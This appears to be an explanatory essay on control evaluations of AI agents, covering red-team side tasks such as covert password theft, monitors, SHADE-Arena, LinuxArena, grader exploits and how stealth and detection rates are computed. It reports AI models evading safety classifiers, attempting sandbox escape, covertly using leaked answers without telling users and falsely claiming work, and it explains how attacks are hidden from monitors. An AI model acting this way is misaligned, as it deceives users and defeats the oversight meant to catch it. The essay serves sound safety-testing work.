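# Control Evaluations of AI Agents as Deliberate Adversaries

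## What is a control evaluation, and why instruct a model to attack?

A control evaluation tests the safeguards around an AI system. Testers instruct a model to act against its operator and measure how often the safeguards catch it. The model is usually an agent, meaning a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, over many steps. It tries to do something harmful and hide it within ordinary work.

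In an invented example, a company's web server has stopped responding because of an error in a configuration file. An agent has to repair the server using its shell, the text interface for running commands on a computer. The repair is the main task. The agent's instructions also include a side task, which the server's owner doesn't know about: copy the database password to a machine outside the company during the repair, without getting caught. The agent lists some files, opens the configuration file, and finds and corrects the error. Along the way it also opens the file that holds the password, a step the repair might plausibly require, and sends the contents to the outside machine, which has nothing to do with the repair.

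A second language model, called the monitor, then reads the trajectory, which is the full record of the attempt, including messages, commands, results and any visible reasoning. The monitor, which can also be a person, scores how suspicious the trajectory looks. If the score reaches a threshold the testers chose beforehand, the attempt counts as caught. No real password is lost, because the testers built the server and planted the password themselves.

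The red team, which may be people or software, plays the attacker. It writes the secret instruction and prepares the attacking model. The blue team designs and runs the defence, so it picks the monitor, decides what the monitor can read and sets the threshold. In ordinary use the operator treats the agent as something like a member of staff, but here the agent belongs to the red side because the test is meant to find out what happens if that trust is misplaced.

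Real tests closely resemble the invented one. *SHADE-Arena*, a collection of simulated workplaces, pairs each benign main task with a malicious side task, and LinuxArena does the same on working Linux machines. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models from outside the companies that make them, built a similar prototype, described in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). The monitor expects the agent to do only the main task, and the hidden side task serves as a proxy for sabotage or for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test). The approach began with work at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, in 2023. In a later post, *Why it's hard to make settings for high-stakes control*, Redwood describes it as an adversarial game with a fixed set of tasks, a definition of failure, and researchers who develop defences and attacks.

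### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a system can do, while a propensity is something it tends to do. For safety, what matters about a propensity is how likely the system is to act on it without being instructed to. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes roughly this distinction. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes a stricter definition of capability from recent philosophical work, in which a system has the capability to do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried".

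Capabilities and propensities need to be measured differently. Many capability tests rest on item response theory, a psychometric method in which the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve. In its simplest form the chance is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The chance is one half when the two are equal, and it rises with ability. Propensities don't follow this pattern, since a person can be too cautious for one job and not cautious enough for another. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) therefore extends the curve to propensities, with the ordinary capability model as a special case. The later battery gives each item a lower and an upper bound, and places a model on a scale from −3 to +3 by checking its responses against those bounds.

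The first experiments covered four traits: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, which is the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about. None of these is close to a desire to sabotage, but *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* reports that among systems of similar capability, differences in these traits predictably affected how well the systems did their tasks. A capability score alone is therefore a poor predictor of behavior. The battery also relies on testers being able to move a model up or down the scale just by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before it starts work.

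A control evaluation instructs a model to attack, raising one propensity, the willingness to attack, as far as an instruction can. The instruction supplies the "trying" in the philosophers' definition, and the test measures what the model can get away with.

### Assuming the worst

Nobody has a dependable way to find out whether a model wants to attack. Models with hostile aims and models with good aims both have every reason to behave well while their developers are studying them, so good behavior doesn't distinguish them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acknowledges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 (a system card is the report a developer publishes about a new model) that a sufficiently clever model might fool the company's assessment by hiding its intentions or abilities.

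A control evaluation gets around this by taking hostile intent as given. Some simple probability makes the logic plain. For any one piece of work,

P(undetected harm) = P(the model attacks) × P(the attack succeeds undetected, if the model attacks).

The first factor is unknown, but the test estimates the second. Since the first factor can't exceed 1, the product can't exceed the second. If attacks succeed undetected 2% of the time, the chance of undetected harm on that piece of work is at most 2%, however likely the model is to attack. This limit depends on the attacks in the test being at least as good as those the model would make on its own. The real chance could be higher than 2% if the model holds back when instructed to attack, or if it would wait for an easier moment in real use.

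Anthropic's risk reports, which argue that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophe, assess the two factors separately. For each route to catastrophe, Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) states how much reassurance comes from the model's capabilities, how much from its goals and propensities, and how much from the company's ability to detect and respond to dangerous behaviour. The first claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Separate claims address misalignment, meaning goals or conduct that conflict with what the developer intended. The first claim could hold even if Anthropic were wrong about its models' goals.

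Testers also instruct models to attack because real misbehaviour by agents is scarce, and good records of it are scarcer. In its *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), METR said the field had no public collection of such incidents with reliable labels and realistic settings, which limited how well the field could measure the accuracy of its monitors. METR released 10,919 agent transcripts to help fill the gap, including some in which testers had prompted the behaviour.

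Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launching helper agents with those checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. That figure includes only the cases the monitoring found. Nobody knows how many it missed, because there is no independent count of the true cases. In a control evaluation, the testers know which trajectories contain an attack because they instructed the model to attack.

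Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations*, written in the time of Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also presents its tests as preparation for much more capable models. In one test, human participants made fictional business decisions that involved more reading than they could get through unaided, and the model was told to steer them to the wrong decision without arousing suspicion. Developers could learn from this without believing that Claude 3 Opus was plotting against businesses, and they would like to have a working test before they need one.

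Ordering a capable model to attack carries some risk, which US agencies have acknowledged in official guidance. On October 16, 2026, three agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend that operators use humans and AI systems to red-team both their control measures and their monitors, but use AI systems only where actions beyond the agreed scope could not harm critical systems.

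### Other safety tests

People often confuse control evaluations with tests that measure other things. The most familiar of these tests measures whether a model refuses a user's harmful requests. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested the model in its coding tool on 61 malicious requests, such as help with malware, and 61 sensitive but legitimate ones, running each ten times. The model refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the legitimate ones. In a control evaluation, refusal interferes with the test. If the agent with the broken server declines to steal the password, that is reassuring, but the monitor has nothing to catch, so the testers learn nothing about the monitor.

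A second kind of test checks whether a model misbehaves without being told to. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues collected cases from high-stakes simulations in which agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, or mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Anthropic's behavioural audit of Mythos 5.1 included tasks that the model could finish only by breaking out of its sandbox, the sealed environment in which it ran. The model sometimes tried to reach outside, but failed. It tried about as readily as Claude Opus 5 and much less readily than Claude Mythos 5.

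These are tests of propensity, and the rules for building them are almost the opposite of those for a control evaluation. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* advises testers to avoid even implicitly nudging the model towards the bad behaviour, because it may take the nudge as an instruction. The model should also not realise that it is being tested. In a control evaluation, the designers explicitly tell the model in writing to behave badly. They can do this because they aren't trying to learn whether it would have had the idea by itself.

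Prompt injection tests are the easiest to confuse with control evaluations, because they too involve an agent, a job and a hidden instruction. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants the instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email in an inbox that the user wants summarised. The agent is the target, and it passes by ignoring the planted text. In a control evaluation, the red team instructs the agent directly to attack, and the rest of the system has to defend against it. Anthropic reports results from a prompt injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan, with 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios. Against Claude Fable 5.1, which is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with more safeguards, an attacker had a 0.1% chance of succeeding with one attempt and a 1.0% chance with fifteen.

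A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence of how a model will do on the others. Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests more often than Opus 5 (90.3% against 83.6%) but refused malicious computer-use requests less often (85.71% against 93.75%). Fable 5.1 was the more resistant of the two to injected instructions, with attacks succeeding 1.0% of the time against 4.8% after fifteen attempts. Anthropic counts Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at completing covert side tasks undetected.

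The new US guidance makes one of these distinctions in its definition of a "control incident". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies define it as an incident in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed it, so whatever an agent does because of a prompt injection counts as instructed. Control evaluations help prepare for control incidents, but by the same reasoning the theft of the password from the invented server would not be one, because the testers ordered it.

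### The adversary in computer security

The practice of assuming an enemy comes from computer security, where engineers call a system secure only against a specified adversary. A cipher may protect a message from an eavesdropper who can only listen but fail against someone who can alter messages in transit. Cryptographers therefore define an idealised opponent by its goal, what it can see and change, and how much computing power it has. They then treat security as a game between this opponent and the system's users.

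They also measure the adversary against a baseline of guessing. An adversary's advantage is its chance of breaking the system minus the chance of breaking it by guessing. If the secret is a single yes or no, a guesser is right half the time, so an adversary who is right 60% of the time has an advantage of only ten percentage points.

A control evaluation specifies the same elements. The adversary is the agent, its goal is the side task, and its powers include its access to the machine and whatever it knows about the monitor. The power to learn from the defence matters most for interpreting a result. An oblivious adversary has to plan its whole attack in advance. It may know how the defence works, down to the code, but it doesn't see what the defence does during the attack. An adaptive adversary watches how the defence responds and adjusts its next move.

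On the invented server, the attack is oblivious if the red team writes one instruction, the agent carries it out, and nobody revises anything after seeing the monitor's scores. It is adaptive if the red team studies the scores, rewrites the instruction and runs the agent again. Adaptive attackers are harder to stop, often much harder. Anthropic warns that testing for prompt injection with a fixed list of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model may withstand all of them and still fall to a new one. Some of its tests therefore use attackers who refine their attacks on the same scenarios used in the test, with many attempts at each. Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive assumption, since real outsiders usually can't see the system they are attacking and risk discovery each time they try.

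If the monitor on the hypothetical server catches nine attempts in ten, that figure describes the monitor at one threshold, against one model following one set of attack instructions. Unless readers also know how many times the red team revised those instructions, if at all, they can't tell whether the monitor is strong or the attacker is weak.

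## How is a test built on a working computer?

To run the test on the invented web server, the testers have to build the server, break it in a way the agent can repair, plant a password worth stealing, and set up a way to check afterwards whether the agent repaired the server, stole the password, or did both. A mistake in any of these steps can change the score even if the model and the monitor stay the same.

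### The machine and what the agent may do on it

Testers often start with a container, a closed-off workspace that behaves like a separate computer but shares the core of its operating system with the host machine. Containers take few computing resources to run, and every attempt can begin from an identical copy. But their security depends on how they are configured, and Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Grades the Agent?* that current models can already exploit a badly configured one. A virtual machine isolates the agent more strongly because it runs its own operating system.

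Isolating the test environment matters more here than in most tests, because the agent has been told to do harm. Testers can't count on the agent to notice that it has left the environment. When Anthropic reviewed cybersecurity tests in which Claude had reached the real internet, it found that the model tended to disregard or misread the evidence of where it was.

Complete isolation would spoil the test, since an agent can't send a password to an outside machine if there isn't one. The testers can add a second computer of their own to stand in for the outside world. Some repairs also need a real connection, for instance to download software, and for these the testers can allow a short list of destinations. An agent can still misuse a permitted service, because the filter that enforces the list checks only where a connection goes, not what it carries.

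Permissions inside the machine also need careful thought. To repair the web server, the agent has to edit a configuration file and restart a program. This often requires administrator rights, which would also let the agent read almost anything, including the password file. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li, et al., 2026) lists excessive permissions among eight recurring flaws in agent benchmarks, with administrator rights inside the sandbox as one example. In a control evaluation, however, those rights may be correct if the agent would have them in real use. Giving the agent more or less access than it would have in deployment will make the theft unrealistically easy or hard.

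### Two tasks and two checks

The main task consists of a written instruction, a machine in a known starting state, and a program that checks the result. For the broken server, the program can simply request a web page and check whether one comes back. The side task needs its own check, which is harder to write because the agent is trying to leave as little trace as it can.

One approach is to generate a new random password for each attempt. If that exact password turns up on the second computer, the agent must have sent it there. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar method for agent benchmarks in general, which is to plant hidden random values, known as canaries, that an honest agent has no reason to read. If an agent reproduces one, it has accessed something it shouldn't have, and nobody should trust its score. The planted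 password in a control evaluation works the same way, except that it proves the harm took place.

Other kinds of harm are harder to check for. If the side task is to weaken a firewall rule, for example, trying a connection that the original firewall would have blocked is a better check than comparing the text of the rules before and after. The text can change without any loss of protection, and a change to some other setting can also reduce protection. Trying a connection will still miss an agent that opens the firewall temporarily and closes it before finishing.

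Testers also have to verify that the checks work. Houlamy and colleagues did this when they moved existing coding benchmarks to a safer grading system. Before accepting a task, they ran four kinds of submission through both the new grader and the old one. The task's reference solution had to pass both graders, an empty submission had to fail both, and plausible wrong answers had to get the same verdict from each. Attempts to cheat had to fail the new grader, even if they passed the old one. A control evaluation could use most of this method. An idle agent should fail both the main check and the side check, an honest agent should pass the main check and fail the side check, and a scripted theft should pass the side check.

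### The record and the verdict

As the agent works, the testers' software saves each message, command and result, along with any visible reasoning. An agent with administrator rights can alter files on its own machine, including logs, so Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest recording tool use and file access from outside the agent's environment.

Auditing a result requires more than the agent's trajectory. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,385 records of agent attempts, also using each task's specification, the agent's submitted work, and the grader's output. Without the grader's output, for instance, an auditor can see that an agent copied an answer but not whether the agent got credit for it.

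The testers count an attempt as a stealth success if the side-task check shows that the agent completed the side task and the monitor's suspicion score stayed below the threshold. A failed attack does not raise the stealth rate, even if it attracts no suspicion.

### SHADE-Arena and LinuxArena

Anthropic runs two such tests on its new models. According to its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, they indicate how well a model could subvert the company's alignment assessment or internal monitoring. If a model did too well on them, the company could no longer trust its other evidence about how the model behaves.

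Anthropic used a version of SHADE-Arena with 24 pairs of tasks for the September 2026 card on Mythos 5.1. The main task in each pair is a long piece of office or software work. The monitor is Claude Opus 4.8, with the same prompt that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. It reasons step by step about the whole trajectory before giving a verdict.

Anthropic runs the agent with extended reasoning off, at low effort, and at maximum effort, and the monitor reads the agent's reasoning in each case. It also runs a version where the monitor sees only what a user would see. This favours the attacker, and Anthropic treats it as an upper bound.

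Anthropic calculates a stealth rate for each of the 24 tasks, then averages the rates with equal weight to get the final figure, regardless of how many valid attempts each task had. One task can therefore contribute at most 1/24, or about 4.2 percentage points, to that figure. A model that succeeded every time on one task and never on the other 23 would get the same score as a model that succeeded about once in 24 attempts on every task, but the blue team would need to respond to them very differently. This matters in practice because stealth successes on SHADE-Arena came mostly from a small number of tasks, according to Anthropic's July card.

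In LinuxArena, the main task is software engineering or system administration on a real Linux machine. Redwood Research developed LinuxArena with the evaluation firm EquiStamp, and Anthropic uses an adapted subset because it more closely resembles how the company deploys its models. The side tasks include sending a credential out of the system and weakening a firewall rule. The monitor sees the agent's full transcript, including its reasoning.

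Anthropic changed the LinuxArena setup between its July and September cards. In July the monitor was Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic reported results with the monitor's reasoning on and off. In September the monitor was Opus 4.8 and always reasoned, and Anthropic varied the agent's reasoning instead. Readers can compare models within one card, but a difference between the two cards may come from the change of monitor.

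In both settings, Anthropic counts an attempt as a stealth success when the agent completes the side task and evades the monitor. The agent is also told to do the main task, but the definition doesn't require it. An attempt in which the agent copied the password and left the web server broken could still count, provided the neglected repair didn't lead the monitor to flag it.

### What a shell changes

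A designer can nearly list the harm an agent could do if its only tools are for reading and sending email. This is harder when the agent has a shell, because it can run any program its permissions allow and write new ones. It may have a dozen ways to get a password from one machine to another, and a side-task check that looks for one of them will miss the rest. Checks on a real machine therefore work better when they test for the result, such as the password's arrival, than when they look for a particular command.

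The record also gets longer. The theft might take two commands out of two hundred, and the monitor has to read all of them. The record is still incomplete, though. When the agent writes and runs a program, the record includes the program's text and output, but not necessarily every change the program made to the machine.

Programs that agents write can also go wrong by accident. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe a fictional benchmark in which an agent looking for security flaws writes a testing tool that is itself flawed. The tool crashes, and the grader counts the crash as a vulnerability, although the only flaw was in the agent's own code. Similarly, in a control evaluation, a badly written repair script could leave a firewall open, and the side-task check would then record harm the agent did not intend.

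Finally, commands have lasting effects. As Houlamy and colleagues point out, an agent keeps acting through its code after it finishes, so a check that runs at that moment may come too early. The effects can also carry over to the next attempt. If one agent opens the firewall and nobody resets the machine, the next agent may complete the side task without doing anything. Houlamy and colleagues found a similar problem in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. One task tested two halves of a program in the same environment, which let one half tamper with the other and pass. Their own system destroys the test environment after every case and starts the next from a fresh copy.

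### Fitting the two tasks together

Suppose the agent that repairs the web server is also instructed to alter the payroll records. Repairing a web server never requires opening those records, so the monitor would catch nearly every attempt just by checking whether the agent had opened them. The testers would learn very little about how well the monitor detects a well-hidden attack.

Too much overlap between the main task and the side task causes a different problem. Suppose the main task is to loosen the firewall so that customers can reach a new service, and the side task is to weaken the firewall. An honest agent in a hurry might open more than it needed to, and it is unclear whether that counts as harm. The side-task check might record a completed attack while the monitor reasonably judges it to be ordinary sloppy work. This would raise the stealth rate without showing how well the agent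 hides attacks or how well the monitor detects them.

The password theft falls between these. The repair gives the agent a reason to look through the directory that holds the password file, so most of the attack looks like ordinary work. The one step an honest agent wouldn't take is sending that file to a stranger's machine, and the monitor has a fair chance of detecting it.

Testers can measure the overlap between a main task and its side task by giving the agent only the main task, with no hostile instruction, and running the side-task check anyway. If the agent often passes that check without trying to, the pair is a bad one. A small number of SHADE-Arena tasks account for most of the stealth successes, and they may be worth checking this way, although their side tasks may just be easier to carry out.

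However, a test collection without ambiguous pairs may produce lower stealth rates than a patient attacker could achieve. An agent that wanted to do harm could choose its moment, and it might well choose the kind of work this collection leaves out, in which sabotage and carelessness look alike.

### Faults in automatic grading

In 2026 several research groups audited the automatic checks in agent benchmarks, and the checks did poorly. These benchmarks measure ordinary capabilities such as coding and web research, and none is a control evaluation. But they share many parts with control evaluations, and there's no obvious reason why a check on a side task should be easier to write than a check on a repair.

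Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to search a benchmark for flaws and then write a program that exploits them. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, and its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. The most damaging designs put the agent and the grader in the same environment, or had the grader rely on output that the agent could have altered. In other cases, the test came with the answers stored where the agent could reach them.

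After one round of repairs, nearly all the original exploits failed, but BenchJack found new ones, and the repairs cut its success by more than half on only four benchmarks. Those four had sounder designs to begin with. After three rounds, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10% of the tasks on each of them, and none on two. Wang and colleagues concluded that the other benchmarks had design flaws that patches to the code couldn't fix.

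BenchJack shows how an agent could exploit a benchmark, while Shao and colleagues looked at what agents had actually done. They counted a score as misleading only if the benchmark exposed a shortcut, the agent used it to get a result, and the grader gave credit for that result. In Frontier Science, a set of scientific research problems, 331 of 494 successful attempts (67.0%) had a misleading score, mostly because the agent had found the source paper and copied its solution. In AutoLab, another benchmark, 24 of 36 did. No other group of attempts exceeded 21.7%, and five groups had none. These rates are weak evidence about whole benchmarks because some groups contained only attempts that already looked suspicious. The language model that did the labelling also missed 9 of 38 cases of copying in a hand-checked sample of Frontier Science attempts, so the true rate there may be higher.

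For five cases Shao and colleagues could also measure the size of the error. They defined it as

G = S_exploit − S_intended,

the score with the shortcut minus the score without it. On a scale from 0 to 1, G ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. Frontier Science attempts that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others 0.403, a gap of 0.447. The gap of 1.00 came from a grader that gave full marks to an empty submission. In that case the agent hadn't exploited anything, and the fault lay entirely with the grader.

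Agents vary in how they treat such openings. Anthropic reviewed 850 transcripts of Opus 5 on dangerous-capability tests and found sixteen in which the model noticed a way to get more points from a grader but chose not to use it, for instance because that would be "gaming" the test. Claude models have shown less restraint with leaked answers. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 coding tasks whose solutions were already in the container, such as in a newer release of the same software or in an earlier change that someone had reversed. The model used a leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Opus 5 did so even more often, though the sample was small.

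The most thorough remedy so far is SplitBench, a grading system built by Houlamy and colleagues. In one of its tasks, the agent must extend a small programming language so that "abcdef"[::2], which picks out every second letter, returns "ace". An ordinary grader runs its tests, which contain the answer "ace", on the same machine as the agent's code. That code could read the answer or just report that every test had passed. SplitBench sends only the expression to the machine running the agent's code, then compares whatever comes back with "ace" somewhere that code can't reach, so a false report of success doesn't earn a pass.

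Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of 202 tasks from two benchmarks, and SplitBench agreed with the original graders on 98.7% of attempts. The original graders accepted 230 of 429 attacks written during the conversion. SplitBench accepted none, as expected, because a task was admitted only after it rejected its attacks. In a harder trial, agents could read all the grading code but not the answers, and SplitBench rejected 75% of their completed attempts. Most of the others succeeded because the original tests accepted work that didn't solve the task, a weakness that separating the grader from the agent doesn't fix.

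### Which way the faults push a control score

In a control evaluation, the most direct damage comes from the side-task check. Let s be the true share of attempts that do the harm and escape the monitor, and q the share that do no harm and also escape it. If the check misses a fraction m of real harm and wrongly credits a fraction f of harmless attempts, and these errors are unrelated to the monitor's verdict, then

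measured stealth rate = (1 − m)s + fq.

If the true stealth rate is 10% and another half of all attempts do no harm and go unnoticed, a check that wrongly credits one in ten of those harmless attempts adds five points, raising the measured rate to 15%. A check that instead misses one real theft in five lowers it to 8%. Lenient checks can distort the result a lot because an agent that has done nothing wrong is rather likely to get past the monitor. For the same reason, the grader that rewarded an empty submission would work very badly as a side-task check.

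Overlooking harm is worse than being too lenient, because it makes safeguards look better than they are, while leniency errs on the side of caution by making the model look more dangerous than it is. The benchmark audits were checking capability scores, so they mostly searched for credit that agents hadn't earned and offer less evidence about checks that miss things. Such checks do exist, and one reason Houlamy and colleagues give for excluding tasks is that a benchmark's reference solution failed the benchmark's own tests.

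Some scoring rules that suit capability tests would distort control evaluations if testers copied them unchanged. SplitBench counts a crash or timeout in the agent's code as a failure, which is sensible when the agent is trying to pass. In a side-task check, the same rule would record "no harm" whenever an attack broke the check. Anthropic excludes attempts that produced errors. If errors are random, this doesn't change the results on average. But it makes the stealth rate too high if clumsy attacks tend to crash the machine, because those failures drop out of the count, and too low if successful attacks tend to crash it.

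Faults in the main task matter less, at least under Anthropic's definition, which ignores whether the agent finished that task. But they can still affect what the monitor flags. An agent may look suspicious just because it copied a leaked solution, and if the monitor flags it, the stealth rate falls for a reason unrelated to the side task. Honest agents copy leaked solutions too, so the false-positive rate would also rise. If testers require the agent to finish the main task, a lenient check of that task raises the stealth rate and a strict one lowers it.

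An agent could also tamper with the side-task check and get credit for a theft that never happened. That would raise the stealth rate, although the tampering would usually appear in the trajectory, where the monitor might catch it. The risk is greater when testers automatically search for the attack instructions with the highest stealth rate, as Anthropic does, because the search will favour any instructions that benefit from a faulty check.

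SplitBench doesn't solve this for system administration. Of the 22 tasks that Houlamy and colleagues couldn't convert, most either required a certain speed or depended on a program that has to keep running, such as a web server, which files alone can't capture. For many side tasks, though, the testers can use a computer that the agent doesn't control to watch for the harm. They can look for the password on the machine that was supposed to receive it, or try to get through the firewall from the other side.

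## What do the scores measure?

Each attempt on the invented web server produces a side-task result and a suspicion score. The testers collect these from many hostile attempts, along with the monitor's scores for some honest attempts, and calculate rates from the data.

### Four rates

- completion rate = hostile attempts that complete the side task ÷ all hostile attempts
- detection rate = hostile attempts that the monitor flags ÷ all hostile attempts
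- false-positive rate = honest trajectories that the monitor flags ÷ all honest trajectories
- stealth rate = hostile attempts that complete the side task and escape the monitor ÷ all hostile attempts

Only the false-positive rate uses honest trajectories, so to calculate it, testers also have to run agents with just the main task. "Honest" means that nobody told the agent to attack, which is how Anthropic defines benign transcripts in its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5. If such an agent does something reckless and the monitor flags it, the flag counts as a false positive, even though the operator would probably want to know about the action.

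The detection rate and the stealth rate don't add up to 100%, because an attacker can also fail without attracting attention. A hundred hostile attempts might divide like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side task completed | 28 | 22 | 50 |
| Side task not completed | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

Here the detection rate is 58% and the stealth rate is 22%. The other 20 attempts did no harm and were not flagged. Counting every unflagged attempt as a successful attack would put the attacker's success rate at 42%, nearly double the true rate of 22%.

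Testers could also calculate the detection rate from the completed attempts alone, which gives 28 out of 50, or 56%. The two rates are close in this table. If the monitor had flagged only 5 of the failed attempts, the rate for all attempts would drop to 33% while the rate for completed attempts would stay at 56%, so testers need to report which one they used.

### Does the main task count?

Anthropic used two measures of success when it introduced SHADE-Arena in 2025. "Overall success" required the agent to complete both the main task and the side task and keep the suspicion score below the threshold. "Evasion success" did not require the main task. The strongest models achieved evasion success almost 60% of the time, but no model exceeded 30% on overall success.

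The stealth rates in Anthropic's 2026 cards follow the looser definition. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic describes its measure as the rate of "successfully executing sabotage without being flagged by a monitor", which doesn't specify whether performance on the main task counted. Comparing an overall success rate from 2025 with a stealth rate from 2026 could therefore show an increase due entirely to the change of definition.

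The looser definition suits harm that takes a single act and can't be undone, such as stealing a password, which succeeds whether or not the web server works again. The stricter one accounts for how failing at the assigned task can expose or interrupt an attack. An owner whose server still won't start will look into it, and may find the theft even though the monitor missed it. An agent that kept failing would also stop being given work, which matters if the harm takes months of small steps.

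On the same attempts, the looser definition gives a rate at least as high as the strict one, so it is the more cautious choice. Publishing both would be better, along with how often honest agents complete the same main tasks. If honest agents repair the server 60% of the time and attacking agents 55% of the time, a server that still doesn't work is hardly evidence of an attack.

### Clumsy attackers and good monitors

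A stealth rate is the product of two other rates:

stealth rate = completion rate × share of completed attempts not flagged.

The top row of the table above comes from a real test, in which Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 on LinuxArena with extended reasoning off and instructions that limited it to one short sentence per turn. The model completed the side task in about half of its attempts, and its stealth rate was about 22%, so the monitor missed about 44% of the successful attacks (0.22 / 0.50). Because "about half" is rounded, the true share could differ by a few points. It would be 49% if the model completed 45% of the side tasks, and 40% if it completed 55%.

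The 44% is much more informative about the monitor than the 22%. The monitor would miss nearly half of the successful attacks by this model working from these instructions, which is what matters to an operator who worries that an attack will succeed.

A low stealth rate can mislead because it may reflect a weak attacker rather than a good monitor. Suppose that in one test the attacker completes 5% of its side tasks and the monitor misses 80% of those. In another, the attacker completes 80% and the monitor misses 5% of those. Both tests have a stealth rate of 4%. If the developer replaces the first attacker with a model as capable as the second but keeps the same monitor, and the monitor still misses 80% of completed side tasks, the stealth rate rises from 4% to 64%.

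Both kinds of low score occur in practice. In the original SHADE-Arena experiments, Anthropic found that models commonly failed because they skipped parts of the task, misunderstood the side task, or claimed to have attempted it when they hadn't, none of which reflects the monitor's performance. In Anthropic's July 2026 tests on LinuxArena, Opus 5 completed the side task more often than other recent Opus models, but the monitor caught nearly all of those attempts. The stealth rate stayed below 1%, mostly because of the monitor.

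The two factors can also move in opposite directions. In the 2025 experiments, Anthropic gave some attackers hints about elaborate ways to carry out the sabotage. The hints sometimes helped, but they often made the results worse, because the models struggled with the harder plan or left obvious evidence of it in their reasoning. An attacker might instead give up whenever the theft looked risky. It would then complete fewer side tasks but escape notice more often when it completed one, so its stealth rate could rise or fall.

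A clumsy attacker also leaves the testers with little evidence about the monitor. If an attacker completes its side task in 5% of 200 attempts, the testers have only ten successful attacks on which to judge the monitor. If the monitor misses eight of them, the standard 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate runs from about 44% to 97%, so the monitor could be anything from mediocre to nearly useless.

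Anthropic weights tasks equally, so dividing its average stealth rate by an average completion rate gives an average in which each task counts in proportion to how often the agent completes it. The 44% therefore mainly reflects the monitor's performance on the side tasks that Mythos 5.1 completed most often.

### The suspicion threshold

Suppose the monitor on the web server scores five hostile trajectories at 95, 85, 70, 40 and 20 out of 100, and five honest ones at 75, 30, 15, 10 and 5. The rates then depend on the threshold:

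| Threshold | Hostile trajectories flagged | Honest trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 60 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 35 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 20 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

Lowering a monitor's threshold can only add flags, so the detection rate and the false-positive rate never fall. At a threshold of zero, the monitor flags everything and has a perfect detection rate. A detection rate therefore means little without the corresponding false-positive rate. The same is true of a stealth rate, because any blue team can push it to zero by flagging every trajectory.

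A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the whole trade-off. The false-positive rate runs along the bottom and the detection rate up the side, with one point for each threshold. If a monitor scored trajectories at random, its curve would follow the diagonal from bottom left to top right. A good monitor's curve climbs steeply at the left, because the monitor catches most attacks at thresholds that flag little honest work.

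The area under the curve summarises the graph in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen hostile trajectory gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the example, the hostile trajectory scores higher in 21 of the 25 possible hostile-honest pairs, so the area is 0.84.

The area under the ROC curve can be a poor guide to how useful a monitor is, because it gives equal weight to every false-positive rate, including those no operator would accept. For example, suppose one monitor recognises half of all attacks with certainty but can't distinguish the other half from honest work. A second monitor recognises half of all honest trajectories as harmless but can't distinguish the rest from attacks. Both have an area of 0.75. If the operator can tolerate a false-positive rate of 1%,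 the first monitor catches about 50% of attacks and the second catches 2%.

Anthropic has chosen thresholds in at least three ways. In 2025, it counted any score of at least 80 out of 100 as detection. This is simple, but two monitors may use the scale differently, so their scores of 80 may not be equivalent. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic set the threshold so that the monitor flagged about 1% of benign transcripts. This makes different monitors easier to compare because they all have the same false alarm rate. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic modelled the monitor on one it had previously used for its staff's coding sessions, with the same threshold that triggered a review. This method comes closest to measuring whether an attack would have got past the company's own defences, although the reader still needs to know how many honest sessions the threshold would flag.

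In September 2026, Anthropic reported its SHADE-Arena and LinuxArena stealth rates without a false-positive rate, so readers can't tell whether the monitor flags one honest trajectory in a thousand or one in twenty. Anthropic uses the same monitor prompt internally, so its staff can presumably tolerate the number of alarms.

A false-positive rate applies only to the kind of honest work that testers used to measure it. A monitor that flags 1% of honest trajectories from tidy test tasks may flag far more in real work, where agents get odd jobs and broken permissions. Testers also need many honest trajectories to measure a low rate. A monitor that flags none of 300 could still have a false-positive rate of about 1%.

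### When attacks are rare

In a test, the red team can make half of all trajectories hostile. In real use, attacks would presumably be rare, so an alarm would be less likely to indicate a real attack.

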